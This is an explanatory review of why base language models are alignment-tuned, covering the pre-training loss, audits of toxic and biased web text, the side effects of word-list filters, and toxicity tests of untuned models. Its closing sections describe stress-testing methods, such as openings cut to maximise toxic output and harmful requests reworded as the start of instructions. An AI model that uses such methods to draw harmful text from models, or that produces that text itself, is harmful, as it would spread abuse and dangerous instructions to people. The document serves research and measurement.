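# Why pre-trained language models need alignment tuning: harmful, biased and contradictory text in web training data, and how far tuning corrects for it

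## What a pre-trained model is, and the argument for tuning it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers build them. Developers first gather text from across the internet and clean it. They then pre-train the model, which means it learns to predict that text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the result is called a base model.

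Alignment tuning is further training that makes a base model follow instructions and avoid harmful, false or biased replies. The result is called a tuned model. Developers train the model to imitate good example replies and reward it for replies that people, or models used in their place, judge to be better.

The usual reason for this extra stage is that web text contains insults, stereotypes, instructions for making weapons and many claims that contradict one another. A program that learns to predict web text learns to predict all of that too.

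### Predicting the next token

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. The models Anthropic trained for *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used a list of 65,536 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. To generate text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

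Pre-training adjusts the model so that these probabilities fit real documents. The measure of misfit, called the loss, is

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t of a training document and p is the probability that the model gave to that token after processing the ones before it. The sum runs over every position. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss; with natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61. An optimisation procedure then changes the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, slightly in whatever direction lowers L. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, leave out the minus sign and maximise the sum, which comes to the same thing.

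The formula has no term for truth or decency. Suppose the words "the capital of Australia is" occur in a thousand training documents, followed by "Canberra" in 700 and "Sydney" in 300. Suppose also that nothing earlier in the documents distinguishes the two groups. If the model gives Canberra probability p and Sydney 1 − p, the average loss at that position is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 1.39, and training would push that probability back towards 0.7. The arithmetic would be the same if the two continuations were a polite word and a slur.

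*A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports a general decomposition of the loss from earlier work at OpenAI. One part is the entropy of the text, its inherent unpredictability, which no model can reduce. The other is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution departs from the text's. Training can therefore lower the loss only by bringing the model closer to the text. In the Australian example, the entropy is 0.61 and the more truthful model's divergence from the text adds 0.78.

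Making the model larger does not change this. Zhao and colleagues reproduce a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind fitted to many training runs. It gives the loss as 1.69 plus one term that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the training text grows. A larger model trained on more text therefore imitates that text more closely. It is generally more capable too, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that making a model bigger does not in itself make it better at doing what its user wants.

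### A question that gets more questions

Even for an innocent request, what a user wants can differ from what a web page would contain. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced InstructGPT, a tuned version of the base model GPT-3. It included both models' responses to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT began to explain that people went to the moon.

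Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022) that GPT-3 is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". On a web page, a question or instruction could plausibly belong to a list of exercises, and the most likely next line is another exercise. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) similarly explains that base models answer questions with questions because their training text includes lists of questions.

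A base model that fails to answer a question may still be able to answer it. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what a list in a piece of code was for, the sample they printed was a set of four multiple-choice options. They had picked the prompt to illustrate the problem, and they report that GPT-3 answered it about half the time. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report that base models tend to repeat the question, add new ones, supply background, and answer in a form that people do not much like.

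There are two separate reasons to tune a base model: it is awkward to use, and its training text contains things nobody wants repeated to the public. The first reason would apply even if the training text contained no abuse or prejudice, because the model would still continue a list of exercises with another exercise. The literature often conflates the two reasons, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

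### Harmful, biased and contradictory text

Text can be harmful because of what it expresses, such as a threat against a named person, or because of what it enables, such as working instructions for a bomb.

Biased text portrays a group in a skewed way. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding by Hutchinson and colleagues that gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction are over-represented in texts about mental illness. Every one of those texts could be accurate, and the selection of topics would still skew the portrayal.

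Contradictory text contains claims that cannot all be true, or values that conflict. For example, two pages may name different cities as the capital of Australia. Values also change over time, and text expressing the old ones stays on the web. Bender and colleagues point to the #MeToo movement, which challenged conduct by powerful men that people had earlier treated as acceptable or as the fault of women. A training collection contains text from both before and after such a change. They worry that technology built on a fixed snapshot of text will entrench the older, less inclusive view, a problem they call "value-lock".

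A single document can be harmful, biased and contradictory. In a forum thread, for example, one person might insult immigrants from a neighbouring country and claim that they commit most of the town's burglaries, a second might post police figures that refute this, and a third might publish the home address of one immigrant family. The thread would be harmful (the insults and the address), biased (the portrayal of the group) and contradictory (the two claims about burglary). Only the first person's claim about burglaries would be false. Insults generally aren't true or false, and the address would be dangerous because it is correct. A model that produced only true statements could therefore still do harm, so accuracy alone is too narrow a target.

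A person or a program can recognise a threat by reading one document, but a skewed portrayal shows up only across many documents, and finding a contradiction often requires comparing two. A filter that scores documents one at a time is therefore well suited to catching threats but poorly suited to catching skewed portrayals or contradictions.

### The argument in five steps

Put together, the case for tuning runs as follows.

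1. Text from the web contains harmful, biased and contradictory content.
2. A model that learns to predict this text will reproduce such content.
3. An assistant that is open to the public must not do so.
4. Developers cannot remove all such content before pre-training without loss.
5. Tuning can change what the model produces.

Therefore developers should tune a base model before the public uses it.

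The claim about web text is factual, and audits of training collections can test it directly. Developers already clean their data, so the relevant audits are of the text that remains. Audits rely on automatic classifiers, which are themselves flawed. Bender and colleagues note that one widely used tool, the Perspective API, gives higher toxicity scores to sentences that merely mention marginalised groups.

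The mathematics of the loss partly supports the claim that models reproduce this content. It implies that a well-trained base model will give a slur about the same probability as it has in the training text *in that context*, which is high after a page of slurs and very low in a cake recipe. How often slurs appear in ordinary use has to be measured by testing untuned models. Researchers can test whether the training text is the cause by varying it and keeping everything else fixed.

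The view that a public assistant must not reproduce such content is a value judgement that no experiment can establish. Askell and colleagues, who want an assistant to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", say that what counts as harmful varies across people and cultures, and that helping a user can conflict with protecting others. Ouyang and colleagues report that even the small group of contractors OpenAI paid to compare outputs, who worked from shared instructions, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The relevant evidence is the record of released products and the disputes over whose standards they applied.

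The claim about removal combines two ideas. The first is that nobody can find all the bad material, a point *Understanding LLMs* (2024) makes about collections measured in terabytes. The second is that removing it can do harm. Korbak and colleagues, drawing on earlier filtering studies, write that removing all undesirable content severely handicaps a model's abilities and can amplify social biases. Bender and colleagues show how filtering could amplify biases. The makers of one large collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, discarded every page that contained any of about 400 listed words, most of them related to sex. Such a rule also removes pages by and for gay and transgender people, including text that describes these groups positively. The proper test is to train models on filtered text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a different reason why clean data would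 not be enough, which is that no collection could cover every task or adequately represent human preferences. This seems right, but it supports tuning for usefulness at least as much as tuning for safety.

Comparing the same model before and after tuning can confirm that tuning changes its output, but how deep the change goes is much less clear. Lin and colleagues took the replies of a tuned model, Llama 2 Chat, to 1,000 requests and checked whether each token was also the base model's top choice. It was at 77.7% of positions, and the differences were mostly in stylistic words and safety disclaimers. This figure may overstate how similar the two models are, because the base model was given the tuned model's reply so far at every step, and a reply that has opened with a refusal is easy to continue as one.

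A result in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The researchers extracted from two tuned models an internal direction associated with behaving as an assistant, applied it to the corresponding base models, and had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions tended to be from the point of view of helpful human characters. Pre-training appears to supply the helpful voice along with the abusive ones, and much of tuning appears to consist of selecting among them. This would explain why tuning takes so little computing and data (under 2% of what went into pre-training GPT-3, by OpenAI's account), but it leaves open whether the other voices are still there, a question that studies of model internals address.

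Even if its first four steps are right, the argument shows at most that tuning a finished base model is one remedy. To conclude that tuning is the best remedy, it needs the further premise that no other does as well. Three studies give reasons to doubt that premise. Askell and colleagues found that a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant was enough to make untuned models act like one. These models often avoided harmful behaviour, although none of the conversations contained a refusal. Lin and colleagues got base models to match or beat some tuned ones with a system prompt and as few as three examples. Korbak and colleagues accept that bad text should stay in the training data, but instead of waiting to tune the finished model, they would mark good and bad passages during pre-training, so that the model learns from both and developers can ask for the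 good kind.

### How the argument took shape

In March 2021 Bender and colleagues gave the best-known argument for the first two steps, but drew a different conclusion from it. They recommended curation, meaning that developers should choose training data deliberately and collect only as much text as they can document. They raised further training of a finished model as a possibility when discussing changing social views, and expected it to need carefully chosen data too.

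Askell and colleagues set the goal for tuning in December 2021 with their three criteria. They treated prompting as a baseline and doubted that it would achieve much, because a prompted model may only imitate some blend of its training text. For example, a model that imitates a human assistant well might offer to book a flight it can't book, whereas an honest assistant has to be accurate about its own abilities.

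In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues called the pre-training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. By then, their tuned models were already the default in OpenAI's service for developers. They said they had aligned the models to the preferences of about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them, not to any broader notion of human values.

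Under the heading "alignment tuning", the survey by Zhao and colleagues briefly argued that models capture both the high-quality and the low-quality parts of their data, so they are likely to generate toxic, biased or harmful content and need aligning with human values. It did not mention contradictory text there. *Understanding LLMs* added that terabytes of data are difficult to clean. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gave the argument its bluntest heading, "Pretraining Produces Misaligned Models", but added that tuning often falls short and that researchers should look for ways to change pre-training itself. *A Survey of LLM Alignment* (2025) likewise recommends rigorous cleaning of the training text. Repetition of the argument across these surveys adds little evidence for it, because in these passages they cite earlier work for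 the link between web text and model behaviour and do not test it themselves.

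## Audits of web text: how much of it is harmful or biased

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of web pages, so researchers estimate what a collection contains by running a classifier on a random sample. The classifier may be a word list, a small trained model or a large language model with written instructions. The main result is the share of pages it flags. To check how reliable that figure is, researchers have people label some pages by hand and compare their labels with the classifier's. Precision is the share of flagged pages that people also judge harmful. Recall is the share of harmful pages that the classifier catches.

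Most audits of English text start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new snapshot of the web every month. Filtered text from Common Crawl supplied 60% of GPT-3's training data (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, 2021).

*What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) was an early attempt to measure what Common Crawl contains. The researchers ran three hate-speech detectors over 1% of the files in a snapshot from late 2020, about 5.8 million pages. A model trained on social media posts flagged 5.2% of pages, an older statistical classifier flagged 4.0%, and a list of hateful terms flagged 6.4%. The totals are close, but the detectors often flagged different kinds of content. The word list picked up racial slurs, the statistical classifier also found debates about racial supremacy, and many of the pages that the social media model flagged were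 pornography with violence against particular ethnic groups. The word-list figure also depends heavily on the researchers' threshold of at least three listed terms per page. A threshold of one term would have flagged 17.8% of pages, and a threshold of ten would have flagged 1.2%. The researchers looked through some of the flagged pages but reported no precision or recall.

### Three million pages

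*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into safe, topical and toxic. A topical page discusses a harm, while a toxic page promotes it or helps someone do it. A word list cannot make this distinction, for example between a page that helps people recover from self-harm and one that encourages it. An encyclopaedia's history of American riots is topical, as is a company's introduction to ethical hacking, but a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic. The scheme covers five kinds of harm, including "ideological harm", such as disinformation and political radicalisation, and "self-inflicted harm", such as suicide, eating disorders and drug abuse.

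The researchers gave these definitions to OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni and had it label one million pages from each of three sources: Common Crawl, C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, filtered using a list of banned words) and FineWeb, a more recent filtered collection.

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxic, total** | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
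| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| **Topical, total** | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Hate and violence | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Ideological harm | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Sexual | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activities | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

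A page can count under more than one harm, which is why the toxic categories add up to more than their totals.

FineWeb's share of toxic pages is close to the raw crawl's, which is surprising for a filtered collection. Sexual content is less than half as common in FineWeb, but every other toxic category is at least slightly more common, and self-inflicted harm is nearly twice as common. Across the three sources, 91% of the toxic pages on self-inflicted harm involve extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts. Most categories are more common partly because the filters also remove harmless pages. Mendu and colleagues found more shopping sites in Common Crawl than in C4 and FineWeb, whose quality filters remove them. This raises the share of everything that remains, including news and health pages, where most discussion of harm takes place.

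Quality filters also seem to be poor at removing harmful text. In the one-third of Luccioni and Viviano's pages whose language was most like a high-quality source such as Wikipedia, the social media model flagged 5.8% for hate speech, slightly more than in the whole sample. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested a filter that keeps pages resembling those that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It removed 45% of the sentences they tested but kept 69% of those that other filters had marked as harmful.

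### How good was the classifier?

Mendu and colleagues report a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 for toxic pages, measured on 491 pages that two in-house experts labelled by hand. A random sample of that size would have contained only about 20 toxic pages, too few for a useful test. The researchers therefore used GPT-4 Omni to search a million pages for anything remotely connected with one of the five harms. They chose most of the test pages from the roughly 50,000 it found, spreading them across topics. The experts assigned 167 toxic labels, so up to a third of the test pages were toxic.

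This matters because precision depends on how many harmless pages there are for the classifier to be wrong about. Let p be the true share of toxic pages, r the recall and q the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of non-toxic pages that the classifier wrongly flags. The share it flags in total is then

f = rp + q(1 − p)

and its precision is rp / f. On the test pages, a precision of 0.87 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 6%. The rate must be lower on random pages, since the classifier flagged only 4.1% of Common Crawl altogether. That makes sense, because the harmless pages in the test were unusually difficult ones. But nobody measured the rate on random pages, and the answer is very sensitive to it. Keeping f at 4.1% and r at 0.79 gives:

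| Assumed false-alarm rate | True share of toxic pages | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 0.77 |
| 2% | 2.7% | 0.53 |
| 3% | 1.4% | 0.28 |

The classifier correctly identifies 97 of every 100 harmless pages, but nearly three-quarters of the pages it flagged in Common Crawl would still be harmless. Its recall may also be overstated, because a toxic page that GPT-4 Omni missed in the initial search was unlikely to enter the test. GPT-4 Omni also did the labelling in the audit.

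The classifier's errors probably do not fall evenly on the three collections. Mendu and colleagues say that it has most trouble with pages that report hateful statements or violence without endorsing them, and such pages are more common in FineWeb. If the classifier mistook one in ten topical pages for toxic ones, that would add about 1.2 percentage points to FineWeb's toxic share but only 0.4 to the raw crawl's. The test of the classifier is also weakest for self-inflicted harm, the category in which FineWeb looks worst, because it included only 12 toxic pages of that kind. The classifier's scores (a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.59) imply that it found ten of them and wrongly flagged seven other pages. The finding that filtering left FineWeb almost as toxic as the raw web is therefore much less certain than the finding that toxic pages survive filtering.

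### A second count, in different units

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) scored a 500-billion-token sample of Dolma 3, the training collection of the open Olmo models, and rated 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5%, as harmful. That share is higher than Mendu and colleagues found even in the raw crawl, but the two audits count different things, so the comparison doesn't show that Dolma 3 has a larger share of harmful text than the web.

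One difference is whether an audit counts pages or tokens. C4's word list shows how large the gap between the two can be. By Dodge and colleagues' totals, the list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the others, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. The gap is smaller in Dolma 3, where harmful documents are 4.7% of the distinct documents in the larger pool from which Minder and colleagues drew their sample. The token count also includes repeats, because the collection contains two to seven copies of some documents that its makers judged to be high quality.

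The audits differ more in how they define harm. Minder and colleagues used a classifier from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which scores text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. A score of 3 covers stereotypes and non-graphic sexual content, but also brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime without detail. A short newspaper item about a burglary could therefore count as harmful, although Mendu and colleagues would at most call it topical, meaning that it discusses a harm without promoting it. Toxic and topical pages together make up as much as 14.5% of FineWeb, so the result can change severalfold depending on whether topical pages are counted.

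Minder and colleagues also checked their classifier by having a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, rescore some of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents with a score of 5, Claude confirmed the score for 2.7% and rated 61% benign. The false alarms included source code, safety data sheets and records of who owns a web address. Claude also lowered the score of 85% of the documents at 3 and 98% of those at 4. If Claude's scores are correct, only between about 0.5% and 1.8% of all documents were both flagged and truly at 3 or above. The range is wide because a document lowered from 4 may still score 3. The researchers accepted these errors because they were using the scores to decide which documents should receive a short moral comment, and a comment on a harmless document does little damage.

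This correction covers only false alarms, but the classifier also misses toxic text. In a test by Maini and colleagues, it missed about a third of the documents that GPT-4o-mini had scored 3 or higher. Taking the audits together, it seems plausible that between 0.5% and 5% of English web pages are toxic, but the audits don't support a more exact figure. Even 0.5% of a 500-billion-token corpus is 2.5 billion tokens.

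Mendu and colleagues audited only English text, and results can be very different in other languages. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) counted recurring Chinese phrases associated with pornography, gambling, games, video sites and garbled text. These made up 79.5% of all the phrases of three or more characters counted in a 2026 snapshot of Chinese Common Crawl, up from 38.0% in a 2025 snapshot. The percentages are of phrases, not pages, and much of what they cover is spam that an English audit would not count. Cleaning evidently helps, since the same method gave 0.5% for WuDao, one of the more carefully curated Chinese collections. But some widely available collections remain badly polluted, including the Chinese part of OSCAR, at 83.4%.

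### Skewed portrayals

Bias needs a different kind of audit because it may not be found in any single page. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025), Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues looked for it in sentences from more than three million English documents in Common Crawl. They searched for 97 words that refer to groups of people and used a small model to discard other uses, such as "blind" in "blind date". A second model classified each remaining sentence as portraying the group positively, neutrally or negatively.

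They then looked for words that are unusually common near each group. For a word w and a group a, they first compute

p(w | a) / average of p(w | a′) over all groups a′ of the same type

where p(w | a) is the probability that w occurs in a sentence mentioning a. Suppose "terrorist" occurs in 6 of every 1,000 sentences about Arabs and in 2 of every 1,000 for the average ethnic group. The ratio is 3. On its own this measure mostly turns up the obvious: for Arabs, the top words include "Palestinian" and "Iraqi". So the researchers compute a second ratio, which compares how often sentences containing both the word and the group are negative with the average for the three possible judgements. That average is always one third. If 80% of the sentences with both "Arab" and "terrorist" are negative, the second ratio is 2.4. The final score is the smaller of the two, so a word scores highly only if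 it is both unusually common near the group and usually unfavourable to it.

By this measure, the words most strongly associated with negative sentences about Arabs include "terrorist", "bomb" and "assaults". For Black people they include "fatally", "cops" and "shot", and for white people "supremacist" and "racists". White people had the highest share of negative sentences of any racial or ethnic group, at over 20%.

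That last result shows that the audit measures lopsided associations, and whether they are unfair is a separate judgement. One sentence that the researchers give as an example of negative regard reports that three white men attacked someone while making racist comments. It is unfavourable to the men, but it isn't prejudiced against white people. Writers may also be more likely to mention that someone is white when racism is the subject. Training a model to predict the text encourages it to learn these associations, whether or not they are unfair. The labels are also only as reliable as the judgements of Mixtral, the language model that the researchers used to train both of their classifiers.

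### What word lists remove

Cleaning can also skew the data, as Bender and colleagues warned about C4's word list. Dodge and colleagues measured the effect by comparing C4 with a version made without the list. In a sample of 100,000 discarded documents, only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The list was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientations than mentions of racial and ethnic groups. The researchers read 50 of the discarded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36% respectively were inoffensive or non-sexual.

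They also estimated the dialect of each document with a model trained on 60 million tweets. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. Still, African American English was already scarce before anyone applied the list. It makes up 0.07% of the documents in C4, and undoing the list's effect would raise that only to about 0.11%. However, a dialect model trained on tweets may fail to recognise the same speakers when they write more formally.

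Stranisci and Hardmeier found a similar imbalance between men and women in web pages from 2024. They counted mentions of people who have an entry in Wikidata, a public database, and checked how many each filter would remove. C4's list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Part of this difference comes from the list working as intended, since the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed most often were pornographic actors. The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. One toxicity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another flagged.

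Besides having side effects, crude filters miss much harmful text. Maini and colleagues tested a profanity detector that developers had used to clean the Pile, an earlier collection. It caught 9% of the documents that GPT-4o-mini had scored 3 or higher. Such filters miss hateful text that contains no rude words, and they can flag pages about sexual health, which can hardly avoid the listed words.

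### From the text to the model

None of these counts shows that the text changes how a model behaves. Mendu and colleagues did not train a model on their filtered data, leaving that to future work, and their HAVOC test used models that other developers had already trained. Udagawa and colleagues cut the negative sentences about each group to at most 1% and more than halved the association between "Arab" and "terrorist" in the text, but did not train a model on the result.

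Dodge and colleagues also compared C4 with a model built on it. They put 294,000 questions to the model, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver, and gave it no information that could settle the answer. The model tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The two findings agree, but they say they had not shown that one caused the other, and agreement on only two groups could easily be a coincidence.

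A much broader comparison, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), makes coincidence unlikely. It used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as claims that Italy is full of lazy people or full of diligent people. For most kinds of bias examined, the more strongly a model's training text linked the group with the stereotyped word, the more the model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence. But the effects of changing the mixture of training text were hard to predict. Leaving out Reddit brought gender bias closer to neutral on both tests used, but moved racial bias in opposite directions on the two.

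## Tests of untuned models: what they write when given the start of a text

Completion tests measure how much harmful text a base model writes, whereas audits count the harmful text in its training data. Researchers give the model the opening of a text, have it generate several continuations, and use a classifier to score each one for toxicity from 0 to 1. The test suits base models because pre-training teaches them to continue text.

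Researchers usually report two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the average, over all openings, of the highest score among an opening's continuations. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual version of the test, gives a formula equivalent to

EMT = (1/n) Σₚ maxᵢ t(cₚᵢ)

where n is the number of openings, cₚᵢ is the i-th continuation of opening p, and t is its score. Toxicity probability is the share of openings with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. Suppose a model writes four continuations for each of two openings:

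| | Scores | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Opening A | 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Opening B | 0.04, 0.09, 0.12, 0.30 | 0.30 |

The expected maximum toxicity is 0.46 and the toxicity probability is 50%, although only one continuation in eight is toxic.

*Aya Model* (2024) points out that both measures rise with the number of continuations. If each continuation independently has probability q of being toxic, the probability that at least one of k continuations is toxic is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With 25 continuations, a q of 2.7% gives a toxicity probability of about 50%.

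### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced this method in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each in half and used the first half as an opening. Five models each wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each opening, which the researchers scored with the Perspective API. GPT-3's toxicity probability was 87% after toxic openings and 50% after non-toxic ones. For the other four models, it ranged from 44% to 60% after non-toxic openings.

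By the formula above, GPT-3's toxicity probability of 50% could arise if only 2.7% of its continuations were toxic. The true share is probably higher, because some openings lead to toxic text much more often than others, but the toxicity probability alone is not enough to calculate it.

The non-toxic openings were also unusual. Toxic sentences are rare online, so Gehman and colleagues took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. About 50,000 of the full sentences therefore scored 0.5 or more, but only about 22,000 of the openings did. So at least 28,000 of the 77,000 non-toxic openings, over a third, were the first halves of toxic sentences. Many of the harmless openings that led every model to highly toxic text contained an opening quotation mark or ended in a phrase such as "full of". A model that predicts web text well should sometimes continue such openings with an insult,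 as the original writers did.

Toxic text was less common without any opening. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic text in 33% of sets of 25 attempts. Because all these texts come from the same distribution, this implies a rate of about 1.6% per text. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), on DeepMind's Gopher models, similarly reports that toxicity without a prompt was low, did not grow with model size and did not exceed that of the training data.

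### HAVOC

RealToxicityPrompts is still in use, but newer tests cover more languages and more kinds of harm. Mendu and colleagues built one of them, HAVOC, from the three million pages in their audit. They used a language model to extract passages related to a known harm and to cut each passage at the point "maximizing the risk of generating toxic content". This gave 10,376 openings.

The study tested six base models: three from the Gemma 2 family, two from Llama 3.2 and one from Mistral. Each model wrote one 200-token continuation per opening, always choosing the most likely next token. GPT-4 Omni labelled each continuation as safe, topical or toxic, using the same instructions as in the audit. The results are therefore shares of single continuations and are not comparable with toxicity probabilities over 25 attempts.

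| Category | Label of the opening | Share of results that were toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Safe | 9.64% |
| Passive | Safe or topical | 12.31% |
| Provocative | Toxic | 76.23% |
| All openings | Any | 26.76% |

Mendu and colleagues define the passive category as in the table, but their figures for individual harms are consistent only if that category contains only topical openings. For hate and violence, the rate over all openings is 3.7%, below both the passive rate (7.3%) and the provocative rate (64.8%). This would be impossible if every opening were either passive or provocative. Under either definition, the overall rate for non-toxic openings is between about 10% and 12%.

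The provocative figure is weak evidence of what the models added, because GPT-4 Omni judged the opening and the continuation together, and a toxic opening could be enough to get the result labelled toxic. This did not always happen. One opening told the reader to deceive a man with a fake pregnancy test, a Gemma model continued with a warning about the damage this could do, and the result was labelled topical. Mendu and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which would be to attach harmless continuations to the same toxic openings and count how many results were still labelled toxic. Judging the two parts together also affects the headline figure, because toxic openings, about a quarter of the total, must account for roughly two-thirds or more of all the toxic results.

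Some of the labels are doubtful even with those openings set aside. In one passive example, the opening reported a claim that microwaves damage DNA and can lead to cancer, and a Gemma model added an irrelevant remark about European women being reserved. The result was labelled toxic, but it is hard to tell whether the health scare or the stereotype was the reason. If GPT-4 Omni made errors here at the same rates as on the audit's test pages, the true share of toxic results after non-toxic openings could be anywhere from 5% to 16%.

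The rates must also be corrected for the choice of openings. HAVOC's passive rate was about double the rate on RealToxicityPrompts under the same settings, and RealToxicityPrompts itself contains far more toxic sentences than the web does. After both corrections, the remaining finding is that base models turned roughly one in ten non-toxic but risky openings into toxic text, and the rate for ordinary text must be lower.

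### The effect of the opening

In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) measured how often each unmodified model wrote at least one toxic text in three attempts, before testing their own method of reducing toxicity. They used three sets of openings: sentences from Wikipedia (BOLD), questions meant to provoke harmful answers (AttaQ), and the most challenging part of RealToxicityPrompts.

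| Openings | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 4B | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| AttaQ | 10.1% | 5.8% | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| RealToxicityPrompts, challenging | 61.7% | 58.8% | 29.5% | 63.9% |

Changing the openings raised Llama's rate about 200-fold. The differences between models are much smaller, and one of them is doubtful. Saglam and Kalogerias describe all four models as lacking safety tuning, but Qwen's developers use the name Qwen3-4B for a tuned model and Qwen3-4B-Base for the untuned one. If Saglam and Kalogerias tested the tuned model, its low scores are not evidence about base models released in 2025.

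The rates also depend on the sampling settings. These figures come from a low temperature, which makes a model nearly always choose its most likely tokens. With a higher temperature and 25 attempts, the rate on the challenging openings rose from 63.9% to 99.1% for GPT-2 Large and from 29.5% to 63.7% for Qwen3.

Other studies find the same dependence on the opening. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, report a toxicity probability for the Llama 3.1 8B base model of 98.75% after toxic openings and 20.33% after non-toxic ones. The results for the Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B base models were within two percentage points of these. They describe the percentage as an average score, but it is higher than the average maximum score of 0.84, so it must be the usual measure, the share of openings that led to toxic text. In the selection of toxic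 outputs they read, insults tended to follow insults and sexual content tended to follow sexual content.

Larger models match the opening more closely. In the Gopher tests, they responded to toxic openings with more toxicity than smaller models did, though the effect levelled off at about 7 billion weights. *Extending the Pre-Training of BLOOM for Improved Support of Traditional Chinese* (2023) reports a similar difference between models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights.

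It also reports that the models' continuations match the toxicity of the opening more closely than the human-written second halves do, and *GLaM* (2021) suggests that language models are sometimes too strongly influenced by their prompts. However, this comparison is skewed against the models because Gehman and colleagues chose sentences by their overall score, and a sentence could score highly with only one abusive half. The toxicity of the two halves is almost unrelated in their collection (a correlation of −0.08), but this may not hold for web text in general.

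Base models mostly match the tone of the text they are given, as one would expect from the mathematics of the loss. This is also why Askell and colleagues could make untuned models behave well with a prompt full of polite conversations. The second step of the argument for tuning, that a model will reproduce the harmful content it learned from, is therefore true mainly in contexts like those in which the content appeared.

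This does not make an untuned model safe to release, because users choose the opening text, and some will choose abusive text. Even with ordinary openings, at Llama's toxicity rate on the Wikipedia sentences, a service that completed a million a day would produce 1,000 to 3,000 texts that the scorer would rate as toxic.

### Dangerous requests

Text can be dangerous without being rude, so some researchers test whether base models will help with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues took existing collections of such requests and reworded them as openings for a model to continue. A request for instructions might become the first words of the instructions. A base model with 1.7 billion weights and ordinary pre-training gave a harmful completion 44% of the time.

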